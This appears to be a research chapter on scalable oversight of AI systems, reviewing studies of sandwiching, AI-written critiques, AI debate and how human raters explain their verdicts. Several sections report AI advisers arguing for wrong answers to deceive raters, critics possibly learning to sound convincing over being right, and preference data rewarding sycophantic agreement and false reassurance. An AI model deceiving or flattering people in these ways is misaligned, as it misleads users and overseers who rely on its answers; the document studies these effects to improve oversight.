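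Training lay raters is another way to test whether their errors come from a lack of skill. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters from the same pool judged 75.1% of sentences correctly in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, after many of them had practised. By then the AI's quotations no longer gave a reliable benefit. This suggests that many of the early errors came from inexperience in checking facts. However, the raters in the two rounds weren't exactly the same, and weaker raters may have dropped out.

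### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed in 2021 that researchers look for tasks on which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts, a setup now called sandwiching. The non-experts work with the model and try to reach the right verdict without expert help. The researcher uses the experts' verdicts only to score the results. If non-experts are right 55% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the model, while experts are right 90% of the time, the non-experts have closed 20 points of the 35-point gap.

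Bowman and colleagues ran an early test in 2022, using specialist exam questions and a time-limited version of QuALITY. Participants who could chat with an unreliable language model did better than the model alone and than they did without it. In the QuALITY test, ordinary readers with enough time to read the whole text served as the experts, so that part of the experiment tested the effects of limited time and access to the text rather than specialist skill. Models have improved greatly since then, and a similar experiment today would need much harder tasks.

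Experts may be unreliable on hard tasks. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. Each specialist had published peer-reviewed work in the area, chose the reports they felt most confident about, and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The tests were 143 claims whose truth the researchers already knew, including 120 with planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly.

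The specialists therefore made 56 mistakes. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones, a false positive rate of at least 27%. A sandwiching study that used such verdicts as its reference would mark some non-experts wrong for spotting errors the experts had missed. Planted errors avoid this problem, because the researcher only has to confirm that each change made a claim false.

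## Giving raters AI-written critiques and debates

When nobody has established whether an answer is correct, researchers can't show raters a correction, but they can have an AI model write a critique of the answer for raters to check. Unlike a correction based on ground truth, the critique may be false, so a rater who marks the answer down after reading it may have recognised an error or been persuaded by a false claim.

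### Why a named flaw is easier to judge

To catch the error in the median function, an unaided rater has to suspect a problem and then think of a list that exposes it. A rater given the critique "For 1, 2, 3 and 4, this returns 3, but the median is 2.5" only has to check a short calculation. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that verifying a bug is easier than finding one.

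Some false critiques are just as easy to expose. If the critique is that the function fails on negative numbers, the rater can run it on a few. But a vague warning that the code is "unsafe for serious use" gives the rater nothing to test, and a rater in a hurry may accept it.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging gets easier when other people have already done some of the work. Their 32 participants, all graduates, answered 64 school mathematics questions. Those working alone were right 66.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.5% for those who first saw two other people's solutions, and to 90.6% for those who also saw two assessments of these solutions. Each stage took about 15 minutes per question. A majority vote of five people working alone, which takes about as much total effort, was right 81.8% of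 the time, so some of the gain comes from pooling several people's work.

AI-written critiques added much less in the same study. On harder mathematics questions, participants working alone were right 43.8% of the time. This rose to 68.8% after they read two worked solutions by the AI model Qwen2.5-72B, and to 70.3% after they also read the model's critiques of those solutions.

### Critiques of summaries

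Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

Each question had three summaries: one written by an AI model, an honest one written by a person, and a misleading one by the same person, with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Six raters worked on each question, two per summary, one unaided and the other with up to eight critiques by the same AI model. They had no time limit, but were to read no more of the text than the task required and list as many flaws as they could. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long.

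Raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws overall. The results most relevant to rater mistakes were these:

| | Unaided | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws in misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |
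| Valid flaws reported per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first two rows in effect compare naive and informed verdicts. The drop from 5.6 to 4.9 suggests that some of the unaided raters' approval depended on not noticing the flaws. If they had noticed the flaws and not minded them, pointing them out should have made little difference to the ratings. The critic model was also trained on critiques written by raters from the same pool, so its critiques of the summaries largely reflected their own standards.

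The main objection, which Saunders and colleagues raise themselves, is that raters may have accepted critiques that were wrong. Raters edited only 15.3% of the AI critiques they adopted, which could mean either that the critiques were good or that raters didn't check them carefully. The misleading summaries help to settle this because the people who wrote them knew where the planted flaws were and could check what raters reported. Raters found these flaws more often when they had AI critiques, so the critiques did reveal real errors.

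But the critiques also led raters to report more false flaws, because the total number of reports rose while the share that were valid barely changed. The figures in the table imply that the number of invalid flaws reported per misleading summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Nobody checked whether the flaws reported in the model-written summaries were valid, so bad critiques may account for part of the drop in those summaries' ratings.

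The experiment also differs from ordinary rating work because raters were told to look for flaws. Most of the extra flaws they found with critiques were minor, often something the summary left out, and lowering a score for a small omission corrects only a small mistake. Raters also found more major and critical flaws. Since different people judged with and without critiques, the study shows the net change in ratings but not how many verdicts reversed.

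Even with critiques, raters missed the planted flaw in 55% of the misleading summaries, so a rater who still approves of an answer after reading a critique may never have learned what was wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise some poor answers but could not write a critique that named the problem. A researcher therefore has to check that the critique mentioned the flaw before counting the rater's approval as persistent.

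### Critiques of code

OpenAI's next major study of critiques, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), used programs written by ChatGPT. The researchers paid experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so the researchers knew where the errors were. The programmers also had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the test harder for AI critics.

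The study compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On errors ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 63% of comparisons.

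CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its critique deleted many of the comments but rarely added new ones. Their critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone, and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. But they still had more of these errors than critiques people wrote without help, so the skilled programmers whose job was to remove CriticGPT's false claims missed some of them.

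Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data. They also warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones. OpenAI trained CriticGPT itself with RLHF, which could teach it to sound convincing instead of being right. The inserted bugs reduce this danger because raters who know about a real error can check whether a critique mentions it.

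McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT identified a problem, another person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

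The 6% figure is somewhat like a re-asking control, although a different person gave the second verdict. But the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these were probably worse to begin with. Some reviewers may also have believed false critiques. To separate these effects, another group would have to judge the answers CriticGPT flagged without seeing the critiques, and someone would have to verify the problems that reviewers accepted.

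### How better detection can lower accuracy

Invented flaws matter more when most answers are right. Suppose raters check 100 programs, 20 faulty and 80 working. A false alarm is a working program that a rater rejects.

| | Unaided | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False alarms | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Correct verdicts | 84 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

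The critiques double the number of errors caught and cut the false positive rate from 60% to 20%. But raters catch only eight more faulty programs and reject twelve more working ones, so they make more mistakes overall. A researcher who recorded only how many programs raters rejected would see an increase from 12 to 32 and might conclude that unaided raters had overlooked 20 faults.

If w is the share of answers that are wrong, critiques improve accuracy only when:

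w × (increase in detection rate) > (1 − w) × (increase in false alarm rate)

In this example, the left side is 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 and the right side is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. The two sides are equal when about 27% of the programs are faulty. In a test set where half the programs were faulty, the same critiques would raise the same raters' accuracy from 67.5% to 80%. Experiments with many planted errors can therefore make a critic look useful when it would lower accuracy in ordinary work.

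A developer who considers a missed bug twice as bad as a false alarm might reasonably want these critiques anyway. But the reversals still mean that the critiques corrected at most eight mistakes and caused twelve.

### Debates about stories

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to judge AI models that know more than their human supervisors. Two models defend opposing answers, and each can point out the other's false claims. The method works only if it is harder to lie than to expose a lie. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

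The first tests with QuALITY's reading-comprehension questions were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers argued for a right and a wrong answer and picked quotes to support each. Raters could look at the story for 90 seconds. Seeing the quotes made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

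Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave raters up to five minutes for each judgment and added rebuttals. Raters were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and the quotes, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. These differences could be due to chance. But when raters had little incentive to abstain, the arguments made them confidently wrong more often.

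Later studies didn't let raters read the story at all. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, most of the human debaters came from New York University's debate team. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters. Raters in both studies saw the arguments and short quotes that the software had checked against the story. Their accuracy was as follows:

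| | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These results are compatible with the earlier failures. In Khan and colleagues' study, unaided raters saw only the question and two answers, so almost any accurate quote would have helped them. The 28-point gain from debate therefore includes the benefit of learning what happened in the story. The 10-point advantage over a single adviser is a better measure of what an opponent adds. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, both groups could consult the story and the quotes, and only the arguments differed.

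Khan and colleagues caution that their results depend on verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent events to support the wrong answer, and a rater who had not read the story could not tell. The debaters' only advantage over the raters was that they had more information, so the study did not test debaters who could reason better than the raters.

The single advisers show how easily one-sided arguments can mislead people. When human advisers argued for the wrong answer, they deceived raters 40% of the time. But raters advised by GPT-4 were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), apparently because its false arguments were easy to spot. A test of persuasion that used only GPT-4 would have greatly underestimated this danger.

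A single adviser can also do more harm when its arguments are more persuasive. Khan and colleagues generated several arguments at a time and kept the ones most likely to win approval. When AI models were the raters, this selection lowered their accuracy with one adviser and raised it with two debaters.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the arguments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The 507 human participants answered questions about scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their subject. Each participant chose between two specific statements before reading the arguments and again afterward.

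Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate result is encouraging, but there was no control group that answered the questions again without reading a debate. With two possible answers, accuracy will drift towards 50% when people guess again, so a group that starts at 41.3% should improve a little without any help.

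Two other groups read debates before discussing them. Accuracy rose after reading, from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but drift towards 50% can't explain them because both groups started just above 50%. Discussion brought no significant further gain in either group. Combining people's separate verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

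Average results for single advisers can hide opposite effects, because a good argument can help or harm accuracy depending on whether it supports the right answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when a single adviser disagreed with their initial beliefs. Among those who began with mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. In many cases, people switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one. Debate led to fewer of these harmful switches and better accuracy than a single adviser.

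People may defer to an AI model even when it isn't trying to mislead them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 participants that a model was usually right, then let them question it about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always copying the original answers of the model, an older one from OpenAI.

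Participants also moved towards that answer when it was wrong. On average, their odds in its favour rose by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 4.5 when it was right. The half who had first read arguments for both sides did better on the questions that the model got wrong, but not reliably better overall. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues found that people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

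This is over-reliance, the tendency to trust help more than is warranted. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, quotations alone did not cause it, but adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts did. When the AI was right, this added help raised raters' accuracy to 86%, about 15 percentage points above unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, raters did significantly worse than they would have alone. These effects offset each other, so overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

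Jain and colleagues also tried a short debate, in which raters saw the AI's case for each verdict. It neither helped nor harmed them, and some may have ignored it. Once raters had practice, seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Critiques that help beginners may therefore mislead experienced raters.

Researchers are also testing debate as a way to produce training rewards directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge scores an answer after seeing a critic's argument about it. If the critic misleads the judge, the reward will reflect the judge's error.

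### Telling an error caught from a rater talked round

The simplest control is to include critiques of correct answers. Otherwise, raters can do well by rejecting every answer that has a critique. The AI should criticise good and bad answers in the same format, and the researcher should count errors caught and false alarms separately. False critiques are easy to obtain because some models will criticise even a perfect answer when asked. The model in Saunders et al., for example, had to produce a critique even when there was nothing to criticise.

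In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. They could also revise their own ratings of the videos, and 17% of the revisions they made after seeing a planted error were misdirected. Experts often noticed a problem in the AI's assessment without changing their own rating, so raters need to be asked separately whether they agree with a critique and whether it changes their verdict.

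A stricter control uses critiques that argue for the wrong side. Suppose raters start with a favourable verdict, and 60% abandon a faulty answer after reading a true critique, while 25% abandon a correct answer after reading a false critique of the same length and tone. If 10% of the re-asking control switch without reading a critique, the excess reversal rate is 50% for true critiques and 15% for false ones. The two rates would match if raters gave in equally to any critique, so the difference of 35 percentage points suggests that they can often tell a real flaw from an invented one. The 15% shows that false critiques still persuade some raters.

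This comparison is fair only if the false critiques are as persuasive as the true ones. As the experience with GPT-4 shows, a model that argues badly for the wrong side makes raters look more discerning than they are. Researchers can have a model write many false critiques, ask a separate group which seem most plausible, and use those. Because this deliberately misleads people, the precautions for false reveals apply here too.

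Researchers also need to know why a rater rejected a faulty answer. A rater might reject the median function because of an invented problem with negative numbers and never notice the real bug. Researchers could check for this by asking raters to identify the faulty line of code or give a list on which the function fails. They could also show another group only an invented criticism of the faulty answer. If that group rejects the answer as often as raters who read about the real bug, the content of the critique made little difference.

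Flattery is harder to test because there may be no correct answer to judge replies against. The studies of critiques and debates above mostly concern summaries, code and factual questions, so they provide little evidence about whether raters would give up undeserved praise. For feedback on a poem, a researcher could show one group a critique of the flattering reply as too generous, and another group a critique of the plain reply as too harsh. If each group agrees with the critique it read, the critiques are steering raters who have no settled preference. If both groups still choose the flattering reply and can explain the critique they read, that is much better evidence that they want the praise.

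## Asking raters for their reasons

Corrections and critiques can change a rater's verdict without showing why the rater preferred the wrong answer. The obvious way to find out is to ask the rater for a rationale, a written explanation of the verdict.

Suppose several raters prefer the reply that agrees the Sun looks yellow from space and attributes NASA's white photographs to camera filters. A rater who writes "It gets the colour right" is mistaken, while one who writes "It's wrong, but it's kinder to the user" has a preference. Many reasons are harder to classify. A rater who writes "It explains more" or "It sounds sure of itself" may like detail and confidence, or may take them as signs of accuracy.

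If raters' explanations were reliable, researchers could use them to sort many verdicts into preferences and mistakes without running a full before-and-after comparison. Several decades of psychology research give reasons to check the explanations before relying on them.

### How to collect a rationale

To keep the verdict naive, the researcher has to ask for reasons afterwards, because a rater who lists each answer's strengths and weaknesses before choosing may notice an error they would otherwise have missed. But a rater who explains a verdict they have already given may justify it instead of recalling what decided it. Expecting to explain can also make raters more careful before they choose. A researcher can measure this effect by asking all raters for reasons but telling only some of them in advance, then comparing the two groups' verdicts.

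A free-text box doesn't suggest reasons to raters, but they often write remarks too vague to use, such as "good answer". Checklist answers are easier to count, and a checklist may help raters admit to reasons they would not volunteer, such as "It was nice about the user's work". But it can also suggest reasons they didn't have. One solution is to show the checklist only after the rater has submitted a free-text answer.

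Researchers can also ask raters to highlight the passage that decided their verdict. "It was more informative" could refer to anything in the reply about the Sun, but a rater who highlights the sentence about camera filters has identified a specific false claim. Researchers can then correct or remove that claim. Both answers should stay on the screen while raters explain their verdicts, so that they don't have to rely on memory.

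### A dataset with written reasons

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released a public dataset in which raters explain their judgments of a wide range of chatbot answers. Three to five raters judged most pairs of answers. They scored each answer for qualities such as correctness and length, chose the better one, said how much better it was, and wrote a free-text justification, which averaged about 100 words.

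The researchers then had an AI model classify what the rationales discussed. For each pair, they used one rationale from a rater whose verdict matched the overall verdict.

| The rationale discusses | Share of rationales |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Length | 23.6% |
| Style, such as friendliness or an authoritative tone | 5.9% |
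| Similarity to the user's writing style or views | 1.4% |

Writing style accounts for most of the last figure. Only 0.3% of the rationales discussed whether an answer agreed with the user's stated views, and 0.03% whether it agreed with the user's implied views. An authoritative tone came up in 0.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their instructions got raters to focus on substance.

The instructions may have affected the reasons raters wrote down more than their preferences. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* rank following the user's request first and correctness second, followed by formatting and clarity. Under them, raters should also favour an answer that challenges a false premise. A rater who enjoyed a flattering answer would know that flattery was not an acceptable reason to prefer it and could easily give one that was. Taking rationales only from raters who agreed with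 the overall verdict also leaves out dissenters, whose explanations might be especially useful in a study of mistakes.

The shares also depend heavily on the counting method. A search for common words such as "accurate" and "incorrect" put correctness at 12.9%, compared with the AI model's 61.4%. Before relying on such figures, a researcher should have people classify a sample of the rationales and measure how often they agree.

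Wang and colleagues also used the rationales to train a reward model to write a comparison of two answers before naming the better one. They trained another to name the better one straight away. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the model trained on rationales scored 88.1 out of 100 and the one trained on verdicts alone scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn why one answer is better more effectively from verdicts than from people's explanations, but caution that they had only about 6,600 pairs and that the explanations had no fixed format. The result doesn't show that the rationales were false, because honest but incomplete explanations could have had the same effect.

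*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor with over 40,000 pairs. It limits rationales to one or two sentences and bars raters from using AI language tools. Without that ban, a researcher might end up studying reasons that a chatbot wrote for a rater's verdict.

### Influences people do not mention

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked why, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

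Something similar may happen when raters compare chatbot answers. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or raters may have favoured the answer they read last. If the order did influence them, their rationales would be unlikely to reveal it.

Philosophers still disagree about what the stockings experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On this view, shoppers might describe their own thinking accurately without knowing what caused it.

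Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that an assertive tone can make a rater think an answer is accurate. If a rater influenced in this way writes, "I chose it because it was more accurate," that is an honest report of the rater's belief, and the researcher can infer that a correction might change the verdict. But a developer who read only the rationale would not know that the tone produced the belief, and so would not know what to fix.

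Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their behaviour with common theories about why anyone would act that way. They proposed comparing people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recount that this research stalled because the possible influences on what people report were so hard to separate. They instead asked people to explain choices they had never made.

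### Explaining a choice one never made

In their original experiment, published in 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants caught no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

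They later compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations given after undetected swaps. They found few differences, whether they counted particular kinds of words or analyzed meaning statistically. This suggests that a researcher can't identify a genuine rationale by how detailed or confident it sounds.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty online raters each saw 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, displayed side by side, and chose the better answer in each pair. On half of the trials, they then saw a single answer on a new page, labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify their choice. On four of these trials per rater, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

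Raters pointed out the swap on only 18 of the 200 trials (9%). In one example, a user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The rater chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object at night apart from the moon. The rater praised this answer as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness.

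A researcher who read that rationale without knowing about the swap would conclude that the rater had chosen the answer because of a false claim, when the rater had actually chosen the other answer.

Wu used AI models, with a manual check, to work out which answer each rationale described:

| The rationale | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described the answer the rater had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
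| Described the answer the rater had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Was too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

Among the rationales from raters who missed or ignored the swap, 111 were specific enough to trace. Of these, 38% were about the rejected answer and 62% were about the chosen one, even though it was no longer on the screen. Many raters therefore remembered something about their original choice, and the 91% figure alone makes their explanations look less reliable than they were.

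Other features of the study limit how far its findings apply to ordinary rating work. The sample was small, and raters could not see the two answers together when they explained their choices. They may have had weak opinions about many of the pairs, since their choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Someone who picked an answer almost at random can easily justify the other one. The swap also came after raters had chosen, so it tests their explanation rather than the choice itself. Wu concludes more broadly that raters partly construct their preferences when asked for them.

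### Noticing without saying so

Some people may notice a swap and keep quiet. In Wu's study, 40% of the raters showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In two experiments, 64 participants chose between photographs or between faces on a computer, which sometimes swapped the image they had chosen for one they had rejected. Their pupils widened more on swapped trials, whether or not they reported the swap, and participants often said afterwards that they had noticed more swaps than they had reported. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people hesitate to speak up and are less blind to their own choices than earlier studies suggested.

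A rater who notices the swap but politely defends the wrong answer misleads a researcher reading the rationales as much as one who never noticed. But the remedy depends on which of these happened, because raters who know their real reasons might give them if the researcher asked differently, for instance by inviting them to report anything that looks wrong with the page.

Better questioning can make people much more likely to notice when a choice has been swapped. *A first person access* repeated the choice-blindness procedure but had an expert interviewer guide people through describing some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps, compared with about 20% in the earlier experiments. Expert interviews would be far too slow for an entire training dataset, but a researcher could use them on a small sample to see how often ordinary rationales leave out the deciding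 reason.

### Inferring reasons from many verdicts

A researcher can also estimate what raters reward without asking them, by looking for features that winning answers have in common. Sharma and colleagues did this with 15,000 pairs from the part of HH-RLHF that concerns helpfulness. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts each verdict from a weighted sum of these judgments:

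P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are similar. The weight α measures how much that feature helps an answer win when the others are equal, and σ is the same function as before. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.24 raises an answer's predicted chance of winning from 50% to 56%, which is about the largest effect that any single feature had. Two such features in the same answer would raise it to about 62%.

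The formula, which uses a short list of features that people can understand, correctly predicted 71.3% of the verdicts on pairs that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of the fitting. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, correctly predicted about 72%.

Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which answer won. It remained so when Sharma and colleagues refitted the formula six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and when they hid individual features, although an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger effect. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

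This seems to contradict the rationales in HelpSteer2-Preference, where raters almost never mention agreement or an authoritative tone. But the two datasets came from different raters under different instructions, so the HelpSteer2-Preference raters may have cared less about these features. A fairer test would be to fit the same kind of formula to the HelpSteer2-Preference verdicts and compare the weights with the rationales for the same pairs. If agreement had a large weight there too, raters would be rewarding something they rarely mention.

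The formula describes raters as a group, so it can't explain why a particular rater chose an answer. It also relies on GPT-4's judgment of the answers. If GPT-4 misses the same errors as the raters, the formula will count a wrong answer as truthful and may attribute the answer's success to some other feature. Even a perfectly estimated weight for agreement would not separate preferences from mistakes.

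### Agreement with users who are right

The regression did not separate warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did in their 2026 reanalysis of three datasets. In all three, the most common result was that the preferred and rejected answers were equally agreeable. This happened in 39.6% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 51.8% in Chatbot Arena and 69.8% in Community Alignment. The pull also varied with the kind of claim and with how much was at stake for the user. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

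| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | 15.1 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| Contested factual claims | 9.8 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| All low-stakes claims | 12.5 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| All high-stakes claims | 2.9 | 16.3 | 1.8 |

These figures weaken the idea that raters generally like to see users flattered. In HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma and colleagues' pairs, raters' preference for agreement is strong when users are right about their own work and weak when the stakes are high. But it is also strong for contested moral claims, where a good answer might point out that people disagree. In Chatbot Arena, the preference roughly doubles when the stakes are high, which is when unwarranted agreement could do the most harm.

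The reanalysis and the regression measure different things, so the reanalysis does not refute the regression. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of agreement while holding other features constant, whereas the gaps in the table also reflect every other difference between the answers. When a user is right, the more agreeable answer is usually also more accurate, and raters may be rewarding the accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that this can still cause trouble in training, because if most of the claims in a dataset are valid, a model may learn that agreement is rewarded and agree even when the user is wrong.

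The same ambiguity affects individual rationales. "It agreed with the user" is a good reason to choose an answer when the user is right, so a researcher has to know whether the user's claim was true before counting the rationale as evidence that the rater prefers flattery.

### Removing the feature a rater cites

A researcher can check a rater's stated reason by removing the feature the rater cites and asking them to judge again. If a rater says they chose an answer for its detail, they should like a version without the extra detail less.

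One of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments worked much this way. Students read an emotional scene from a novel, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the passage, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact of the scene. But students who read the scene without the passage reported almost exactly the same impact.

With chatbot answers, the procedure could run as follows:

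1. Raters compare two answers, choose one, explain the choice and highlight the passage or quality that decided it.
2. An editor removes that feature from the chosen answer and changes as little else as possible. Other people check that the edit worked and that the answer still reads well.
3. After a delay, some of the raters judge the edited answer against the original alternative. Others see an equally large edit to something unrelated, and a re-asking control sees the original pair again.
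4. Raters who chose the same answer but did not cite the feature go through the same three conditions.

Including raters who did not cite the feature shows whether the rationales add anything. In an example with invented numbers, everyone initially chose the more detailed answer, and these shares later switched to the other one:

| Version shown the second time | Raters who cited the detail | Raters who did not |
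|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 15% | 15% |
| Unrelated edit | 20% | 20% |
| Detail removed | 50% | 45% |

Compared with an unrelated edit, removing the detail caused an extra 30% of the raters who cited it to switch, and an extra 25% of the other raters. The detail therefore mattered almost as much to raters who never mentioned it. In this example, raters who cited the detail identified a real influence, but their rationales are nearly useless for identifying which raters it affected. If only 22% of the other raters had switched, the rationales would have been much more informative.

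A rater may give a true reason and still not switch. Someone who liked an answer for both its detail and its friendly tone may prefer it even without the detail, though less strongly. The edit can also remove more than the researcher intended. For example, cutting detail shortens the answer, so the unrelated edit should shorten it by the same amount.

Researchers can use a reward model to decide which features to test. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of 19 features contributed to a reward model's scores for HH-RLHF conversations, then rewrote some of the text to see how the scores changed. Making the tone more positive often moved the model's scores further from the raters' verdicts. A reward model can score thousands of rewrites with little effort, but this one disagreed with the raters on 26% of the original pairs, so researchers still need human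 raters to confirm which features matter to people.

When the passage a rater highlights is false, telling a preference from a mistake requires two groups of raters. One should see the answer without the passage, and the other should see the full answer and be told that the passage is false. If both groups reject the answer, raters probably relied on the claim because they believed it. If only the first group rejects it, raters apparently liked having an explanation whether or not it was true.

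## Asking raters what they endorse

A rater can enjoy an answer, know that it is wrong, and believe that an assistant should not give answers like it. The usual question, "Which reply is better?", combines these judgments into one choice. After the informed verdict, a researcher can ask separately which answer is correct, which one the rater liked, and which kind of answer an assistant should give. The response to the last question is the rater's endorsement, their considered approval of the kind of answer the verdict rewards.

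A good time to ask is the debriefing, the conversation or final page in which researchers explain what an experiment was about.

### Three questions with different answers

Suppose Amir wants to open a café and asks a chatbot to check his budget, which shows a profit of £2,000 a month but leaves out the £3,000 rent. One reply praises his careful planning and confirms the profit, while another points out that he would lose £1,000 a month.

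Lena, a rater, learns about the rent and agrees that the second reply is correct. She still liked the first one more, because it was cheerful and the second read like a letter from a bank. But she thinks an assistant should give replies like the second, since Amir could lose his savings.

Lena has made no mistake, and her three answers are consistent. Her informed verdict depends on what she takes "better" to mean. If she thinks it means "more pleasant to read", the researcher will record a persistent verdict for the wrong answer, and a reward model trained on it will learn to favour false reassurance.

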